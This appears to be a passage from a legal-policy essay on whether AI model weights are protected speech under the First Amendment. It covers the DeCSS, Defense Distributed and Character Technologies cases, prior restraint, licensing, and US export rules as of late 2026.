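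Atkinson and colleagues reject the whole approach because they think speech requires a person who intends to say something. They acknowledge that one could call a model a compressed copy of mostly expressive material. But they argue that if someone accidentally spills a can of paint on a sheet of paper, the police may throw the paper away without raising a First Amendment question. In their view, developers of large models likewise have no particular message in mind and cannot know what the model will output. Barthold (2026) argues the opposite in *AI + 1A*, on the grounds that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the law protects his pictures.

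Developers choose a model's training data and procedure for a purpose, so training is more like Pollock's method than like an accident. Atkinson and colleagues describe the model as an abstraction of those choices. But Pollock offered people a painting to look at, whereas a developer offers weights for people to run. Making something for a purpose doesn't show that it is a message, since engineers design car engines for a purpose without speaking through them.

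The remaining argument that weights are expressive relies on the model's output. The Center for Democracy & Technology conceded that people cannot read weights directly and that this "may prove to be an important distinction". It still thought weights "arguably more expressive than encryption software code", because anyone with the right software can generate a vast range of text from them, and courts recognise a right to receive speech as well as a right to speak. Barthold, who writes about outputs and not weights, supports that right with *Smith v. California*, a 1959 Supreme Court case about a Los Angeles bookseller. A city ordinance made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, even if they did not know its contents. The Court struck it down because cautious booksellers would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. One could similarly argue that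 a ban on weights keeps people from lawful text the model would have written for them.

If readers have a right to receive what a model produces, a ban on its weights is a matter of free speech even if the weights express nothing. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, accept that listeners have rights in a model's output but distinguish the output from the components that produce it. They classify the weights as components and their release as conduct. The disagreement is then about how far restricting the weights also burdens readers, which probably depends on whether readers can get similar text some other way.

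### What courts now ask

Courts have not settled whether even the output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a character on its service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She was careful to say only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", as Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Barthold criticises her for asking whether a human had made an expressive choice behind each output, when developers make many such choices in building the model. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. OpenAI faces a similar dispute over a shooting at Florida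 State University. A victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A case about gun files is closer to the problem of weights. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D printing a working plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech. Krause (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. She wrote that code can be speech, but the person who claims protection must show that the particular use the law restricts communicates ideas. Purely functional code with no expressive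 purpose or use gets no First Amendment review.

Krause told courts to look at the following:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- the purposes for which it operates
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company also argued that its files were protected as information, describing them as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, which is close to what Paradis says about weights. Krause answered that passing on information is not always speech, and cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book. She did not decide whether the gun files are speech. The court upheld the dismissal of the company's case because the company had listed file types without explaining what each file was for or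 what it conveyed, and had turned down a chance to add those details.

Her approach differs from that of the court in *Corley*, which asked whether the code could convey information to a programmer. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict by deciding whether code that communicates something is covered without further showing. New Jersey opposed the petition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and it was still pending in early December.

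Under Krause's test, Touretzky would have a stronger argument if he explained why he posted his exhibits. Showing that they all contain the same algorithm would not be enough. Posting two C versions for programmers to compare uses code to communicate. Someone who offered the finished Windows program so that people could copy films would have a much weaker claim, even though the algorithm is the same.

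A developer who publishes weights would have to make a similar showing. It could argue that researchers will study the numbers, test a published finding against them or learn how a training method changed them. A court might accept these uses as communication between people. But most people who download a model want to run it, and the same 14-gigabyte file serves both groups equally well. Under Krause's opinion, courts should ask which use is being restricted, but the opinion doesn't address a single upload that serves both uses.

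## Whether the law could restrict the release of weights

Even if a court held that publishing weights is speech, the government could still defend a restriction by pointing to how people might misuse the model. The court would then have to decide how closely publication is connected to misuse. Kaplan faced this problem with DeCSS and upheld the ban largely because the program spread quickly and the people who misused it would be hard to catch.

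### How copies spread

In his August 2000 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Kaplan compared DeCSS with traditional book piracy. A book pirate needed a printing press, and the copyright owner could usually trace the copies back to it. Kaplan likened this to an epidemic from a poisoned well, which ends when someone closes the well. He thought DeCSS spread like a contagious disease. Everyone who received it could unscramble films and pass on a perfect copy of the program, so finding the first person to post it would achieve little. He admitted one difference, which makes DeCSS harder to control than a disease. Sick people go to a doctor, whereas people who have DeCSS don't suffer from it and have no reason to report themselves.

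This was the core of Kaplan's answer to Tien, who had objected that code does no harm until someone runs it. Kaplan accepted that some recipients would never copy a film illegally, but he thought it irrational to assume that nobody would, and the misuse would often be untraceable. He wrote that causation in law involves "practical policy judgments", and he judged the link from publication to misuse close enough to regulate.

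Weights spread in much the same way. More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing a ban on open weights. Even they concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace. But large models cost more to run than DeCSS, which anyone with a home computer could use. A model with 7 billion weights fits on a good laptop, while one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so most people who downloaded it would have to rent servers to use it. That would not stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal gang, but it does mean that not every recipient is "infected" in Kaplan's sense, and that the companies renting out the servers have some chance of noticing misuse.

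The defendants also argued that an injunction would be futile because DeCSS was already widely available online. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him. He rejected the argument partly because it would reward defendants for getting other people to break the law, and these defendants had urged their readers to post copies. He also held that an injunction concerns the people before the court. He gave the example of someone about to burn a pasture, whom a judge would stop even if a wildfire were heading for it and part of the grass were already burning.

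Kaplan also barred the defendants from deliberately linking to other sites that offered DeCSS. He expected this to matter mostly for foreign sites, which US law might not reach. To protect ordinary links, he required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew what was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and created the link in order to spread it. Under a similar rule for weights, a news report could link to a foreign download page, but a directory set up to evade the ban could not.

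An American developer today would have a better futility argument than Corley had. It could say that people can already download a comparable Chinese model, and that it played no part in making that model available. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. One American developer reported in September that the Zhipu model's abilities were comparable to those of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

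Under Kaplan's pasture analogy, a court could still enforce a valid law against the American developer. But the availability of rival models also affects whether the law is valid. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule. That is harder to show if anyone can get the same capability from a server in another country.

### Kaplan's three conditions

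Kaplan called his holding "very narrow" and limited it to cases that meet three conditions:

- The program gets round access controls on copyrighted works in digital form.
- There is no other practical way to prevent people from infringing copyright with it.
- The government's motive is to prevent the program from performing its function, rather than to suppress a message.

He did not offer these as a test for other technologies, and a case about weights would probably not involve copyright. But they still help show why DeCSS was a fairly easy case. One possible restriction on weights is a ban on releasing any model that can break into computer systems without human help.

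The comparison between DeCSS and model weights is weakest on what each can be used for. DeCSS had one function, so banning it stopped little else. Kaplan also thought the ban hardly affected lawful viewing, because nearly all films on DVD were also available on videotape, and people could watch the discs on licensed players. A model that can break into computers can usually write ordinary software too, and finding a security flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to exploit it or repair it. The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If the release of weights were banned, some users could switch to a version that runs on the developer's computers, much as film viewers could rent the tape. That would not work for a hospital that may not send its records to another company, or for a researcher who needs to examine the weights.

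A model built for crime would be closer to DeCSS. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, gives the example of WormGPT, which criminals use to write malware and phishing emails. A ban on WormGPT would be narrow enough under Kaplan's reasoning, but its makers built it from GPT-J, an open general-purpose model, and other criminals could do the same.

Whether there is another practical way to prevent the harm depends on the capability. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. For computer attacks, the main remaining option is to repair vulnerable systems, which is slow. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so the government can intervene at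 those points. To justify restricting the weights, it would have to explain why those interventions were not enough.

Motive looks like the easiest condition to meet, because lawmakers who ban a model for its hacking ability are worried about hacking. But much of what a language model does is produce text for people to read. Kaplan considered a similar case in a footnote, a program that teaches a particular view of evolution or creationism. He wrote that a ban on it might well be aimed at content, since the government might object to the message the computer delivers to the student. He added that teaching is less likely to cause a harm that the government may prevent.

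### Immediate and grave risks

Touretzky allowed that the government might limit code for defeating a nuclear trigger's encryption if the risk was immediate and grave. This exception was narrow, because he had just defended publishing the source code of a computer virus. In the *David S. Touretzky Deposition, in MPAA v. 2600*, the studios' lawyer asked him about Melissa, a virus recently in the news, and he said its source code "absolutely" deserved First Amendment protection.

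He did not think the spread of a virus was enough to justify a restriction, though a threat to a nuclear weapon might be. Most of the harm people now fear from open-weight models falls between the two in severity.

Courts have set a similar threshold for orders that stop publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Drawing on that case, Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The phrase comes from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion, though courts often treat it as the test. Mark and Scher found one case in which a court thought a technical secret met this standard. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how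 a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

The bomb's destructive power was well documented. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. The government would have somewhat more evidence now. According to public reports cited by the House committee, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This misuse is serious, but the harm is much closer to that of the Melissa virus than to that of the bomb.

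### Banning release by capability

The most direct restriction would make it an offence to release a model that has a listed capability. Such a law would punish people after they publish, so it would not be a prior restraint, but an injunction to enforce it might be. In the DVD case, Kaplan assumed that his order was a prior restraint and still upheld it. He thought the expression at stake was slight, and a full trial had reduced the risk of suppressing something lawful by mistake.

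California came close to enacting such a law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the developer of a very large model to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extreme capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon that could kill many people. A developer that could not certify this would have had to take precautions against misuse, but nobody can enforce such precautions once the weights are public. Nobel and colleagues see the bill as a departure from earlier policy, in which governments had tried to ban narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption and DVD descramblers, but had never come close to outlawing open software in general.

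Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield defended the bill against free-speech objections in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that it restricted weights because of what they do, and that courts had repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive. In their view, the bill warranted intermediate scrutiny at most. They wrote that it would not matter if no developer could meet the standard with existing technology, just as a state may ban outdoor fires in a dry year even if protesters then cannot burn effigies. They conceded that a state would go too far if it rejected every certification without reading it or deliberately set an impossibly high standard.

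A more recent ruling on the DMCA supports them. In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), computer security researcher Matthew Green and inventor Andrew Huang challenged the Act's ban on circumvention, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to block the ban while their challenge continued. According to the decision, as quoted by Mark and Scher, the Act may incidentally make it harder to express things in code that also facilitates circumvention, but "that expressive activity is not the statute's target". Kaplan had reasoned the same way 22 years earlier.

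The best reply starts from Kaplan's teaching program. DeCSS unscrambled films, but the studios weren't trying to hide anything a viewer could learn from them. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen causes harm through what it tells the reader. A ban on that capability therefore restricts a kind of answer, and an official can apply it only by reading what the model writes. Newman's comparison with recipes also helps the critics, because the reader still has to understand the instructions and carry them out. On this view, the ban targets content, and strict scrutiny applies even if the weights express nothing. Paradis would also apply strict scrutiny, but because he regards the weights as speech.

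This reply is convincing for models that give dangerous advice, but much less so for models that act on their own. A model that breaks into a network by itself doesn't have to persuade or teach a reader, so it closely resembles DeCSS. A legislature that wanted courts to apply intermediate scrutiny would therefore do better to define the banned capability by the actions a model can carry out than by the topics it can discuss.

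Mark and Scher accept much of the critics' point. They think instructions for a biological weapon are speech, and that a court may well apply strict scrutiny to rules that require developers to keep a model from producing them. They argue that the government could still win, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from teaching conflict resolution to organisations it had designated as terrorist, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. The precedent helps their argument less than they suggest, because the Court stressed that the law covered support coordinated with specific foreign groups and left independent speech alone, and a developer who posts weights for everybody is not coordinating with anyone.

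### Requiring a licence before release

A licence would let the government test a model before the weights are public, which is the only time when a refusal can work. It is also a standard example of a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which they compare to object code. (They read *Bernstein* as having refused protection to object code, although the court left that question open.) They nevertheless advise lawmakers to assume that it does, and to include the safeguards that courts demand when officials license speech:

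- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

For a content-neutral scheme, the Supreme Court has relaxed these requirements, though officials still need adequate standards and courts must be able to review their decisions. The level of scrutiny again depends on whether the tests examine conduct, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, or text, such as what it will say about viruses. Critics also worry that a licensing office could unintentionally influence lawful speech, because training a model to pass a safety test can change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

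Kaplan's opinion supports a ban more than it supports a licensing requirement. He wrote that requiring administrative approval for ordinary speech is part of the settled core of what the prior-restraint doctrine forbids. He also justified his own order partly on the ground that it followed a trial, whereas a licence requirement stops publication before any judge has reviewed it. To defend licensing, the government would have to rely on his other reason for the order, that code is mainly functional.

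No existing agency clearly has the power to run such a scheme, so Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a law. They count up to 90 days for the White House to then do a first review of the detailed rules, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for a final review, not including the drafting. Unless Congress shortened the process, the standards could be out of date before the first application arrived. They think classifying AI research as secret would be even harder to defend, because papers are plainly speech and the Pentagon Papers standard would apply.

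Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because the safeguards would burden the government little if a court later found them unnecessary, and without them a court could strike down the whole scheme.

### Export controls and government purchases

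An export control usually works as a licence too. Anything on a public website is available abroad, so a rule requiring permission to export weights would in practice require permission to publish them. In its *Bernstein* opinion, later withdrawn, the Ninth Circuit held that the encryption licence was an unlawful prior restraint, largely because officials had too much discretion and the applicant had no adequate way to get court review. The government has done better on the question of whether export rules target content. Kaplan cited an earlier ruling that export rules for code are content-neutral, and the Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back for the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. In 2008 an Arizona court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

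A control on private transfers is easier to defend than one on publication. If a company sends unreleased weights to a customer in another country, it is moving a product, and blocking the transfer takes away nothing that the public could otherwise have read or used. The government could also control the chips needed to train a model, which avoids most of the free-speech problem. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

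A bar on government purchases is the least restrictive of these measures. It stops nobody from publishing or downloading a model, so it is not a prior restraint. If it depends on where a developer is based or how secure the product is, a court would probably review it leniently because it is a decision about what the government buys. But the government may not use its contracts to punish criticism. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that even a contractor whose contract the government may end at will has some protection against such retaliation.

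A law that stopped private citizens from downloading a Chinese model could raise a First Amendment issue. Developers in China have no First Amendment rights there, but Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Whether *Lamont* applies to downloading weights depends on whether a court treats the file as something to read or as a machine to run.

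### The rules in December 2026

The US government tried to control the export of weights once. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 1,200 times as many as the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example. It exempted published weights, so a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. The exemption follows the general practice of US export rules, which don't restrict most published technology and software, though it seems odd as a security measure.

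The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it never enforced. It formally rescinded the rule only on 19 November 2026, as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule restricts exports of chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide for clients by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concern chips and access to them, and none bans publishing weights.

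There is political pressure both for and against restrictions. The July letter from Microsoft and others asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared computing and data. In November, the chairs of the two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, as telephone companies had once depended on Huawei's equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. DoorDash, one of the companies the chairs investigated, had signed the July letter.

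The chairs made 12 recommendations in a report that has no legal force. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says they want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Private companies run much of that infrastructure, so the second ban would go beyond government purchasing, but it would still regulate how companies use a model, not what anyone may publish. The chairs also want the government to build an American open-weight initiative.

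No court appears to have ruled on a restriction on publishing weights. The Supreme Court had not decided whether software is speech when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, and Defense Distributed is now petitioning it to take up part of that question.
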